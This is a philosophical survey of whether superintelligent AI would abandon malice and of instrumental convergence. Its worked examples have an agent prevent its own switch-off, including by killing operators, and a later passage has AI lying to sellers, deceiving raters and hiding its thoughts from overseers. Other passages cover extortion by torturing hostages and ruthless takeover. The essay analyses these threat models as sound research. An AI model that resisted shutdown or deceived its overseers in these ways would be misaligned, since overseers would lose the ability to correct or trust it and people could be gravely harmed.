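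The example is weaker than it looks. Einstein, who was Jewish, didn't need exceptional intelligence to see what was wrong with Hitler. More importantly, the scientists who opposed Hitler presumably cared about other people already, so they only had to learn which policies were cruel. The planner with a minus sign before welfare already knows which policies are cruel, and chooses them for that reason. To give up malice, it would have to want something else, and a good argument has to explain how more knowledge could change what it wants.

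### Moral knowledge

If some things are objectively wrong, a superintelligence should be able to discover which ones, and the discovery might move it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treated this as a possible problem for the orthogonality thesis, and he returned to it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). Applied to malice, the argument goes like this:

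1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. This is moral realism.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would know these truths.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is moved to do it. This is moral internalism.
4. One of the moral truths is that agents ought not to be malicious.
5. Therefore a superintelligence would be moved to stop being malicious.

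Häggström calls the first three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that they are all true, but they aren't fringe views. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether any of them are true, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. The figure for internalism was 41.18%, against 44.80% for externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act right and have no motivation at all to do it. If the two answers were independent, about 27% of the specialists would hold both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower.

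The fourth premise is easy to overlook. Häggström points out that nobody knows what an objective morality would require, and that it might not favour humans. If only the total amount of pleasure mattered, a superintelligence that knew this would have a strong moral reason to replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. That would be a disaster for humans, but it wouldn't be malice. Retribution is a harder case for the fourth premise. Some people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and that it can be right to want this for its own sake. If they are right, a superintelligence that knew all the moral truths might be malicious towards the guilty, in the sense used here, and see no reason to stop.

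A lot also depends on how strong a motive the third premise supplies. Häggström has in mind an internalism that compels any sufficiently intelligent agent to act on what it knows. Many internalists believe something much weaker. Some say only that moral judgements move people who are psychologically normal, or who are rational in a demanding sense, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others accept that a stronger desire can defeat the moral motive. Suppose a malicious agent has this utility function:

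*u*(*o*) = −*b*(*o*) + *k* × *m*(*o*)

As before, *b* measures how well Beth fares. The new term *m* measures how far the outcome conforms to morality, and *k* is how much the agent cares about that. Under this weaker internalism, *k* must be above zero once the agent judges that it ought not to hurt Beth. If *k* is tiny, the agent is slightly reluctant to torture her but does it anyway.

In his main reply, Dung grants the internalist claim that a sincere moral judgement always brings a motive, and asks what this implies about amoralists. An amoralist understands morality very well in theory but doesn't care about it. He might be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives his friends sound ethical advice, but feels no inclination to do what he says people ought to do. Internalists usually allow that such a man could exist, but deny that he is making a genuine moral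 judgement when he says "I ought to keep my promise". Some think he uses "ought" in an inverted-commas sense, to mean roughly "what other people call obligatory". Others think he hasn't fully mastered moral words.

Internalism therefore limits what counts as a moral judgement, not what agents can exist or what they can do. Dung imagines a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips. Strong internalism is compatible with this. It implies only that the machine wasn't sincere when it said killing was wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting". A malicious superintelligence could likewise write an excellent book on why cruelty is wrong and use it to win its victims' trust.

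A defender of the argument might answer that an agent with no genuine moral judgements has no moral knowledge, and so isn't a superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to outperform humans in virtually all domains. This reply settles little more than whether to call the agent a superintelligence. The agent could still surpass every human at physics, strategy, persuasion and predicting what moral philosophers will say, which is more than enough to make it dangerous. To rule out such an agent, the defender would have to show that a mind without moral motives would also be bad at those other things.

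### An intelligence that can question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, come closer to showing this. Their target is the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity, which they accuse of using "intelligence" in two senses. When people say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they imagine something like a human mind, only better. When they say that any intelligence can go with any goal, they mean skill at reaching whatever goal the agent has been given. Müller and Cannon accept both claims in their respective senses, but don't think they can be combined. Their reasoning gives an argument against lasting malice:

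1. An agent that can take over the world must be able to step back from its task and reconsider what is relevant.
2. An agent that can do this can also reconsider its final goals.
3. A superintelligence that reconsidered a malicious goal would find it bad and drop it.
4. Therefore a superintelligence wouldn't stay malicious.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the first premise with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier, since it has no information about anything outside the board. In the usual story of AI catastrophe, a chess program becomes dangerous when it realises that it could win more games by taking over the electricity supply, and by then it is thinking like a general.

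Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program and list the thoughts it would need to have. It can think that it can't win if someone turns it off, that bribing its opponent would work, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. The standard story assumes that it never thinks "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", or that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery. They see no principled reason why a mind capable of the first thoughts couldn't also have these.

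Häggström answers that they confuse two meanings of having access to a thought. A superintelligence can certainly *consider* whether some things matter more than Go, since humans can, but it might not *accept* that they do. Greater intelligence can make a mind less likely to accept a claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" means more important by a Go-playing program's own standard, which is how many games it wins, then the claim is false and a very intelligent program will see that. If it means more important for human happiness, the program can agree and carry on, because it doesn't care about human happiness.

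Müller and Cannon's list includes the thought "Stabbing the human hurts them, and should thus be avoided". A sadistic agent could reject the conclusion that stabbing should be avoided without making any mistake about stabbing. It would still need to know that stabbing hurts, because the more reliably it knows what hurts people, the better it can hurt them.

The second premise, that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals, is hard to deny, and neither Häggström nor Dung denies it. But Dung argues that being able to revise a goal doesn't give an agent a motive to do so. He gives the example of someone who wants his football team to win. If he gave up that goal, he might join the other side and hurt the team's chances, so the goal itself gives him a reason to keep it. Similarly, a malicious agent considering whether to become kind will normally notice that kindness would lead to less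 suffering, which gives it a reason to stay malicious, since it wants more. It can recognize that kindness is morally better without wanting to become kind, just as a vegetarian can recognize that steak is a better source of iron without wanting to eat it.

But humans do sometimes change their final goals after thinking about them. Müller and Cannon consider this strong evidence that an intelligent agent could do the same, so Häggström and Dung need to explain why a machine would be different. Dung suggests that the right comparison may be with basic drives, since nobody reasons their way out of wanting oxygen. Häggström suggests that people change their goals because they have never known exactly what they want. They try different ways of living until one suits them, and their friends and culture easily influence them. He compares a machine with a clear goal to a heroin addict who robs his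 mother to pay for the next dose. In his view, such a machine wouldn't have people's uncertainty about what they want.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its goal. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximise them. He later admitted that this reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which his opponents doubt.

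The dispute therefore seems to depend partly on how the machine works. For a planner with a definite function, Häggström and Dung have the better argument. A machine with a loose collection of half-formed aims might use some of them to criticise the others, as people do. Even then, reflection would have to start from aims the machine already had. A person who is cruel to his rivals but loves his children could start from that love, but an agent with no kind motives would have no such starting point.

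Dung also finds some evidence in how developers train AI. With reinforcement learning, they can make a system excellent at maximising almost any reward they choose. Some programs have found a way to collect points in a video game by moving in circles indefinitely. They are very good at this, and getting better doesn't lead them to assess whether it is worthwhile. But Dung admits that developers may not be able to produce broad, real-world competence with just any reward, and that systems trained in other ways may not have goals in the same sense.

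### What psychopaths show

The philosopher Peter Railton, in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), looks for a connection between intelligence and morality in the way minds learn. He describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as, roughly, being reliably able to notice what matters ethically about a situation or a person, and to respond to it in a fitting way. His argument, as Dung presents it, can be put this way:

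1. Learning to respond to the features that matter for knowledge and learning to respond to the features that matter for ethics depend on each other.
2. A superintelligence has learned to respond extremely well to the features that matter for knowledge.
3. Therefore a superintelligence would probably also respond well to the features that matter for ethics.

Part of the evidence for the first premise is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If their coldness came with poor learning in general, removing a mind's moral sense might inevitably damage the rest of it. Railton thinks ethical sensitivity could be hard to remove from a very capable system "without serious impairment" of its general intelligence, though he doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

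Other research on psychopathy suggests that people can understand morality without caring about it. The psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite work indicating that people with psychopathy can be highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well, but lack the empathy to be moved by them. Dung mentions psychopaths as possible real-life amoralists. Both sets of findings could be right if psychopathy impairs some kinds of learning and leaves others intact. But even if most psychopaths reason badly in some respects, one who reasons well and understands moral requirements is enough to show that a human brain can have the understanding without the concern. It would be surprising if a machine could not, since its designers might build its parts separately.

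Psychopathy may also be the wrong comparison. The psychopath in these discussions is indifferent to other people's pain, and that indifference might well go with a lack of attention. A sadist, however, notices fear in a face as quickly as a good nurse does, and responds by making it worse. Railton's description combines detecting ethically relevant features with responding to them appropriately, and a sadist does only the first. So learning about the world may well make a mind very sensitive to suffering, but that mind could still want more of it.

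### Goals that a machine has to learn

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to get ethics out of the process by which a machine would acquire a complicated goal. The argument has several steps:

1. A complex final goal is too complicated to program in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn it.
2. Learning a final goal means making one's aims and beliefs fit together coherently.
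3. Software that can copy itself has no sharp boundary between its own goals and those of its successors and predecessors, who include its human designers.
4. Making one's goals cohere with everybody's goals is more or less what ethical reasoning is.
5. Therefore a superintelligence with a complex goal would be ethical.

To support the first premise, Petersen shows how much a simple instruction leaves out. A machine told to maximise paperclips has to decide whether staples count, and whether a paperclip 20 nanometres long counts if it can't hold paper. Human misery would be at least as hard to specify, because it includes grief, boredom and the pain of a stubbed toe. Petersen's argument therefore applies to most malicious goals too.

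Petersen uses the second premise to answer a puzzle he traces to Hume. If an agent changes its final goal because the goal falls short of some standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its final goal all along. If there was no standard, the change was arbitrary and the agent learned nothing. Petersen thinks coherence can serve as a standard without being a goal. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer warm company to money, he seems to change what he values and to be better for it.

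The third premise is the boldest. Petersen supports it with the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who doesn't care about any pain she will suffer on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to hospital. Hortense seems more like two people in conflict than one person with odd tastes. Petersen infers that a single agent must cooperate with its future selves. Petersen then argues that a program that can copy itself will see little difference between a future self and a descendant, or between a past self and the people who designed it. Even if its designer was a mad scientist bent on revenge, the program will see that her goals aren't sharply separate from other people's, and will eventually take everyone's goals into account.

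An old objection is that coherence doesn't make an agent good. The philosopher Allan Gibbard described a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering. Petersen accepts that coherence alone might not be enough, which is why he needs the third premise. But that premise isn't enough either. A machine might study its designers' goals to work out what they meant, and a spiteful machine might study everyone's goals in order to frustrate them, but neither would have to adopt those goals. And even if the boundary between agents is blurred, many cases are clear. A malicious program could treat ten thousand copies of itself as one agent and still regard a human prisoner as someone else.

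Petersen himself gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, and he excludes any whose goals are simple enough to need no learning. The other 70% would include indifferent machines as well as malicious ones.

### Values as a filter for what matters

A more recent version of the entanglement argument comes from Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Francis Heylighen argues that no agent can think about everything, and that values tell it what to think about:

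1. The number of possible courses of action in the real world is far too large for any agent to examine.
2. An intelligent agent therefore needs values to pick out what is relevant.
3. Language models acquire these values from human writing, along with their knowledge.
4. Therefore their intelligence isn't independent of human values, and they will tend to act ethically.

Chess illustrates the numbers behind the first premise. If a player has about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns, there are 30^60 possible sequences, or about 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. Animals cope with so many possibilities because evolution has given them shortcuts, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, which saves them from having to learn by experience which berries are poisonous. Heylighen thinks language models cope by predicting plausible text. If a prompt begins a sentence about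 killing innocent people, the model's continuation will probably describe the killing as wrong, because people usually write that. Its design for a paperclip factory won't include human flesh as a raw material.

Heylighen is probably right that an agent can't get far without some sense of what is relevant, but it doesn't follow that this sense must be benevolent. An interrogator who wants to break a prisoner ignores most of what is in the room and concentrates on what the prisoner fears. His aim guides his attention as effectively as a doctor's would. The sense of relevance that a language model picks up from human writing isn't purely benevolent either, since people have written a great deal about revenge, torture and war. Heylighen himself says that models need guardrails to refuse harmful requests, and that users can sometimes get round these guardrails.

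He cites evidence that language models get better at moral reasoning as their general reasoning improves. Myers and Everett cite some of the same research but explain it differently. They think more capable models match human moral intuitions better largely because developers have trained them to, and they say that capable models that never had this training, or had it removed, don't show the same alignment. If so, the trend shows that developers can make capable systems behave well, but it doesn't show that capability alone is enough.

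Entanglement could still be partly right. Häggström, developing a suggestion from Armstrong, imagines an agent that keeps revising its final goal and asks which goals it could settle on. It could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only on the goal that morality prescribes if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There might also be a moderate number of goals it could settle on. Intelligence would then rule out many goals, but the remaining ones wouldn't all be good, and none of these arguments shows that every malicious goal would be ruled out.

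### Complete empathy

The philosopher David Pearce, in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, thinks that cruelty depends on ignorance of a particular kind. A sociopath knows that his victims suffer, but in Pearce's view he doesn't fully know what their suffering is like. Pearce's argument has the following form:

1. What an experience feels like from the inside is an objective fact about the world.
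2. A truly complete superintelligence would grasp such facts fully, and would do so by feeling other beings' pain as its own.
3. No mind can wantonly inflict pain that it feels as its own.
4. Therefore a truly complete superintelligence can't be cruel.

Pearce models a superintelligence's understanding of others on mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else touched. He imagines a far more powerful form that would let a superintelligence understand people's feelings better than they do themselves. He thinks ordinary people lack this understanding because natural selection favoured creatures who put themselves first, and he suggests that "perhaps we're all quasi-sociopaths" by the standards of such a mind.

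Pearce restricts his conclusion to "full-spectrum" superintelligence. He accepts that an unfeeling machine might turn all available matter into "dolorium", a substance that suffers, without any insight into what it was doing. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the machine has any experiences. So even if Pearce is right about minds that feel everything, an unfeeling machine could be superintelligent in the usual sense and still aim to cause suffering.

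The argument also depends on treating understanding pain, sharing it and caring about it as one thing. Understanding someone's pain means knowing what causes it, how bad it is and how the person will react. A skilled torturer needs this knowledge. Sharing the pain means feeling something like it oneself, as people do when they wince at a stranger's injury. Caring about it means wanting it to stop for the other person's sake. A donor can care about patients without sharing their pain, as when he pays to treat a disease whose pain he can't imagine. A passenger who finds a baby's crying unbearable may share its distress but not care about it, and just put on headphones.

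The second premise is that anyone who understands a pain also shares it. But a person who had toothache last year still knows what it is like, and remembering it doesn't hurt, though it may be true that nobody can know what toothache is like without ever having felt anything similar. A superintelligence could presumably feel a kind of pain once, learn what it needed and then stop. Pearce might say that its understanding would no longer be complete, but it would still understand enough to be cruel.

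The third premise is that an agent that shares others' suffering will refrain from causing it. This is plausible for most creatures, because they dislike pain and avoid it, but less plausible for the malicious person Schopenhauer described, who will accept some harm to himself in order to hurt others. An agent that wanted suffering for its own sake might likewise be willing to bear its share of the suffering it caused.

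Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give another argument against the second premise. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they offer an explanation of why people wince when someone else drops a rock on his toe. Our ancestors needed to predict one another and had very similar brains, so they evolved the shortcut of using their own brains as models of other people's. Pretending was never perfectly separate from feeling, so imagining another person's pain hurts a little. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a "glorious accident". An AI doesn't begin with a humanlike brain or body, so it can't take the same shortcut and has to learn about human pain as it learns about anything else unlike itself.

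Yudkowsky made a similar point in an earlier essay, *Sympathetic Minds*. He asked why an AI would force its own mind into the state it wanted to predict when it could build a separate model of the other mind.

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* gives a reason to doubt that the separation would be so complete. A system that learns a general model of the world tends to represent the same thing in the same way wherever it occurs, so it might use one internal representation for an action or a feeling, whether its own or somebody else's. To avoid any overlap, it would have to represent its own pain and another's as entirely unrelated, which would be a strange and inefficient way to learn. This seems a fair objection to the claim that empathy was purely an accident of primate history. But the machine would have human-style empathy only if it had something like pain of its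 own, and even that might not rule out malice, since humans have empathy and some still torture people.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, illustrates a further problem with the step from sharing to caring. It describes an AI that wants only to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. Someone urges it to change itself so that it can feel happiness. The AI correctly predicts how happy it would be and that it would never want to change back, but it refuses because there would be fewer cubes. Likewise, most people would refuse a pill that made them care only about cubes, even if they knew they would be glad of it afterwards. An agent can understand another state of mind perfectly, including how good it feels, and still not want to be in it. If an agent can know exactly how its own future joy would feel and not want it, it should also be able to know exactly how someone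 else's present pain feels and not care about it.

### Why people expect intelligent machines to be good

People tend to expect a more intelligent machine to be kinder, even if they have never heard these arguments. Myers and Everett tested whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence in nine studies with 3,895 participants. They preregistered the studies, which means they recorded their plans before collecting the data. This makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

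In one study, 695 people in the UK read about either a man, Tom, or an AI, OmegaAI. They read that experts had rated Tom or the AI as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality, and then said what else they expected of him or it. Participants rated Tom and the AI as more moral when they were described as highly intelligent. In another study, participants read that a pill had made Tom superhumanly intelligent, or that a breakthrough in machine learning had done the same for OmegaAI. The increase in intelligence raised people's opinion of the AI's morality more than their opinion of Tom's.

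These answers might have reflected only the reasonable belief that a smarter machine would know more about morality. So in later studies Myers and Everett defined intelligence strictly as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation. Competence meant understanding moral norms, predicting which actions would turn out well or badly, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. Motivation meant wanting to avoid harm, to help others and to be fair. Participants expected greater intelligence to increase both.

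In the last study, 365 people were asked directly how the boost in intelligence would change Tom or the AI. The table gives each expected increase as Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by how widely the answers varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Expected increase | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
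| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Participants expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These expectations are compatible, since a powerful machine can do a lot of damage even if it means well. Results on danger varied across the studies, and in one, people thought a more intelligent AI would be very slightly less dangerous. Myers and Everett suggest that people may find it less natural to imagine an intentionally cruel AI than a cruel human.

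Surveys can't settle whether intelligence makes machines moral, and Myers and Everett don't claim that theirs can. Participants expected the smarter machine to care more about others, even though the definition of intelligence applied equally to good and bad goals. This might have been a sensible guess if they assumed that a company able to build a brilliant AI would also train it to behave, but the descriptions didn't mention such training. The feeling that a superintelligence would obviously outgrow cruelty may therefore come from a habit of judging minds this way, and it is weak evidence that one would.

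## Can an agent do the same harm with no ill will?

A dangerous superintelligence might never have been malicious, even if intelligence doesn't force an agent to give up malice. A machine that clears a city to build factories kills everyone who lives there without wanting anyone to die. Many of the people who worry most about AI think this kind of disaster is more likely than one caused by malice, because agents with many different harmless-sounding goals could have a reason to do terrible things.

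### Why different goals lead to the same means

A charity and a drug cartel want very different things, but both can do more with money, and neither can do anything once someone shuts it down. Instrumental convergence is the claim that artificial agents with very different final goals likewise have reason to pursue the same means.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument in two papers in 2008. According to Bostrom, Omohundro held that all advanced AI systems would probably have certain "basic drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Few people feel an urge to fill in a tax return, but they do it because not doing it would cause trouble that interferes with most of their other plans. An AI could protect itself for the same sort of reason.

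Bostrom describes five of these means. Like the machine that counts sand, an agent with a goal about the future usually has a reason to survive, and like Dung's football fan, it has a reason to keep that goal. Greater intelligence would help it make better decisions, and better technology would help it carry them out. It also has a reason to acquire matter and energy, since good enough technology could turn them into almost anything, including computers and defences. For software, he thinks keeping the goal matters more than survival, because a program can lose one copy of itself with little effect on its goal if other copies continue the same work.

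There are exceptions. An agent with excellent advisers may not need to be clever itself. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself to it and digests part of its own brain.

Acquiring resources is probably the most dangerous of the five for people. Even an agent with a modest goal could keep taking more. Bostrom describes an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check its count repeatedly. If checking doesn't sacrifice anything it cares about, it has no reason to stop. Humans depend on matter and energy that such an agent could use, and they might also try to interfere with it.

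An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced the most digits. If it expected more digits from a world without people, it would turn on them immediately. Its goal wouldn't have changed, and its attitude to people needn't have changed either.

### A decision without hatred

Suppose an agent's goal is worth 100 to it if people leave it alone. It thinks there is a 0.3 chance that they will switch it off, which would leave it with nothing, and it could prevent this at a cost of 5. It compares two numbers:

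EU(let people decide) = 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

EU(prevent the switch-off) = 100 − 5 = 95

The agent prevents the switch-off. Neither hatred nor fear of death is part of the calculation, and the 100 could stand for paperclips or cured patients. The agent would make the same choice whenever it thought the chance of a switch-off was above 5%. It would also choose the method that reduced its total least, so if killing the operators reduced the total by 5 and persuading them reduced it by 6, it would kill them.

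Existing programs pursue goals in this unemotional way. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* gives the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer that worked out where its possible moves might lead and favoured the ones most likely to end in checkmate, without desiring checkmate as a person desires food. An AI assistant told to buy a great television at a great price could work similarly, using emails and web pages instead of chess moves, and lying to a seller might be one of the more effective ways to get the deal.

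Training can also encourage deception even when nobody wants anyone to be deceived. If the person rating an AI's answers is wrong about some of the questions, an AI that always tells the truth will lose marks on those questions, while one that works out what the rater believes and repeats it will do well on all of them.

The calculation changes if the agent cares about people. Suppose that preventing the switch-off would lower their welfare by 50, and that the agent gives their welfare a weight of *w*. Prevention is then worth 95 − 50*w*, and the agent will leave people alone only if *w* is above 0.5. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the more hopeful possibility that AIs might be like countries, which seek power but don't usually obliterate all their competitors, perhaps because they give at least a little weight to the welfare of foreigners. But how much a little weight helps depends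 on the stakes. If *w* is 0.1, prevention is worth 90 and leaving people alone is worth 70, so the agent still prevents the switch-off. If the chance of a switch-off were only 8%, leaving people alone would be worth 92, and the agent would do that instead.

### Do agents pursue power by default?

Several philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence predicts much about what agents will do. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates two claims in Bostrom's statement of the thesis. The first is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue those things. The second doesn't automatically follow from the first. Most people could do more for their goals with a billion pounds, but few try to get it, because trying isn't worth it. Similarly, if preventing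 the switch-off lowered the value of the result by 40, the agent would compare 60 with 70 and do nothing, even though prevention would still make it more likely to achieve its goal.

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that many goals give an agent reason to seek power. For example, suppose a machine can reach ten outcomes, one of which is being off, and someone chooses its preferences among them at random. Being off will be its favourite outcome only one time in ten, so the other nine times it would rather stay on. An obvious weakness of this simple case is that nobody builds an AI by choosing its preferences at random. Thorstad thinks theorems about power-seeking prove less than people have supposed.

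In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from randomly selected desires and gets a mixed result. Rational agents with such desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards keeping the desires they have. The second bias supports Bostrom. Gallow doesn't find support for everything on Bostrom's list, though the first bias might seem to favour preventing a switch-off, since prevention removes a gamble. Salib raises a more specific doubt, arguing that an AI might avoid improving itself because it couldn't be sure of controlling the improved version's goals.

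In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin examines two leading accounts of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and argues that neither supports the frightening conclusions. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. But it isn't obvious what to compare the action with. Seizing a power station may make a machine more likely to finish counting sand than doing nothing would, but less likely than asking for electricity would.

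*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partially defends instrumental convergence. It defines convergence in three strengths and power in several senses, and shows that power in each sense is a convergent goal to some degree. It also concludes that these results are more likely to predict behaviour if agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. That seems right, because a clerk who tries to gain a little power in the office risks losing his job, and most of what he wants may have nothing to do with the office, while an agent that could take over the world could achieve almost any goal by doing so. So the criticisms may apply better to ordinary AI systems than to a superintelligence, which is the kind of agent most likely to get such a chance.

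Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Artificial Intelligence* that the goals that matter are the ones future systems will actually have, which will depend on how people train them. This is a problem both for arguments from what most possible goals would favour and for Gallow's negative results, which assume random desires. But training doesn't reliably produce the goals that developers intend. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It picked up shields to protect itself, and kept collecting them in places with no monsters, where they were useless.

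### Byrnes on planners and imitators

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) considers how developers might actually build an artificial superintelligence (ASI). Byrnes expects the result to be a ruthless sociopath "by default", unless someone invents new techniques. A ruthless sociopath here is an agent that lies, cheats and steals whenever this benefits it, and doesn't care who lives or dies. Such an agent is extremely indifferent, but it doesn't need to be malicious.

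To found a company and run it for years, a machine would have to choose a long series of good actions, and it would almost never do this at random. Byrnes thinks there are only two ways it could do so in practice. One is consequentialism, which here means wanting certain outcomes and searching for actions that bring them about, not the moral theory of the same name. The other is imitation, where a machine learns to predict what a skilled human would do and then does it.

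A machine that searches for whatever achieves its objective will tend to find ruthless methods, because nothing in the search excludes them. Byrnes says such systems "ruthless-ify" innocent objectives. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes an instruction to make the human's happiness as likely as possible, perhaps by forcibly drugging them. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". A system that imitates people has no such tendency, since most of the people it imitates aren't ruthless. Byrnes thinks language models mostly behave well because they get nearly all of their abilities from imitation.

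Byrnes doesn't think imitation can lead to superintelligence, so he doesn't take this as evidence that a superintelligent language model would be safe. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years. Humans in a comparable position invented language, science and industry with nobody to copy. To do the same, the models would need some way to decide which of their new ideas were worth keeping. He thinks that whatever they used to decide would act as an objective, and that they would increasingly serve it as the influence of human writing faded. In February 2026 he believed that the language models of the time could never make that kind of progress. His argument doesn't depend on this, because he expects any system that could make such progress to be ruthless.

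Several commenters on the essay objected that humans also plan towards outcomes, yet built civilisation without all being sociopaths. Byrnes agrees that human kindness is real. He imagines a retired hospice nurse alone in a blizzard with her dying daughter, where nobody will ever know what she does, and predicts that more than 90% of people in her position would comfort the daughter. But he thinks humans are kind because evolution gave them social instincts, and that AI developers don't know how to give a machine anything equivalent. He says only that a solution "probably exists", because for all he knows a kind mind might need to grow up in a human body among other humans.

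Another commenter pointed out that a planner judges outcomes by its own internal concepts, which might include loyalty or keeping promises. A planner that valued loyalty wouldn't treat betrayal as just another option. However, the commenter noted that a long enough search might find plans that the planner's internal measure rated as very loyal but that weren't loyal at all.

A third objection was that pretending to care is hard to keep up. Someone who exploited his friends whenever he could get away with it would eventually lose them. An AI's overseers can watch it far more closely than friends can, and can even examine its internal workings. Byrnes replied that keeping two stories straight is easy, and that people find lying tiring because it upsets them. A clever machine could work out what its overseers were looking for. If developers used what they found inside the machine to train it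 further, they might teach it to hide its thoughts.

The most optimistic commenter thought it more than 50% likely that developers could keep AI systems decent by continuing to train their character while they learned other things, but was less sure about superintelligence. Byrnes expects such training to lose its influence as a machine learns more on its own. Neither could point to a system that had learned on its own long enough to show who was right.

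The human example seems to show that planning towards outcomes isn't enough to make an agent ruthless, and that its values matter too. So the argument is strongest for a machine with one fixed objective that leaves people out, and weaker for one trained with a mixture of imitation, reward and character training. But Byrnes only needs to be right about the machines that eventually become superintelligent, and one of those would be dangerous even if it were indifferent to people rather than malicious.

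### What malice would add

If the agent deciding whether to prevent a switch-off gives people's welfare a weight of −0.5, it counts their loss of 50 as a gain of 25, and prevention is worth 120 to it instead of 95. It would have prevented the switch-off without malice too, and its victims suffer the same harm. Malice changes the decision only when harming people wouldn't otherwise be the agent's best option. Suppose prevention meant giving up 40. An indifferent agent would then value prevention at 60 and the alternative at 70, so it would leave people alone. A malicious agent would add 25 to the 60, get 85, and attack.

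Malice might therefore add little to the risk of catastrophe from a superintelligence that could overpower humanity with little effort. It would matter more for how people could respond and what would happen to them afterwards.

People can make a deal with an indifferent agent if they can supply what it wants more easily than it can take it. In the example, they would only have to convince it that the chance of a switch-off had fallen below 5%, because prevention would then lose it more than it gained. This wouldn't be enough for the malicious agent. Even with no chance of a switch-off, it would get 120 from hurting people and 100 from leaving them alone, so they would have to offer it something else worth more than 20. The planner whose only goal is to minimize welfare would be even harder to bargain with, because it would accept only greater suffering somewhere else. An indifferent superintelligence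 might also refuse to bargain if people had nothing that it couldn't simply take.

Whether the harm ends depends mainly on whether the agent's goal has a limit, rather than on whether the agent is malicious or indifferent. An indifferent agent that wants 32 paperclips may never finish checking them, and an avenger may be content once his enemy has suffered for a year. Malice makes a clearer difference when people get out of the way. A machine that clears a city has no reason to pursue the families who flee to land it can't use, but an agent that wanted them to suffer would go looking for them.

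An indifferent agent will usually find people less trouble dead than alive, because the dead don't interfere or use resources. It has no reason to make the deaths slow, and it would keep people alive only if they were useful, for example as workers. A sadistic agent, such as the planner that prefers torment to death, needs living victims. A commenter on Byrnes's essay thought that a future under a sadist's control could be worse than death for this reason. A spiteful agent is less predictable, because if it only wanted to frustrate people, whether it killed someone could depend on whether that person wanted to live.

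An agent with no ill will could kill as many people as a malicious one, but it would rarely have a reason to cause as much suffering.

### Extortion

Extortion is an important exception, because an extortionist has a use for suffering. Suppose an AI wants computers that belong to a government, and threatens to torture hostages unless it gets them. The AI doesn't care about the hostages, but it chooses whatever torture the government would find hardest to bear. If it carries out the threat, an observer couldn't tell it from a sadist, because it will keep its victims alive and look for the things that hurt them most.

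The difference would show in other situations. A faked recording of screams would serve the extortionist just as well if the government believed it. It would have no reason to torture anyone in secret, and it would usually stop once it got the computers, since people won't give in to an extortionist known to continue anyway. A sadist would have no use for the recording, would be glad to torture someone in secret, and might well continue after the government had handed over the computers.

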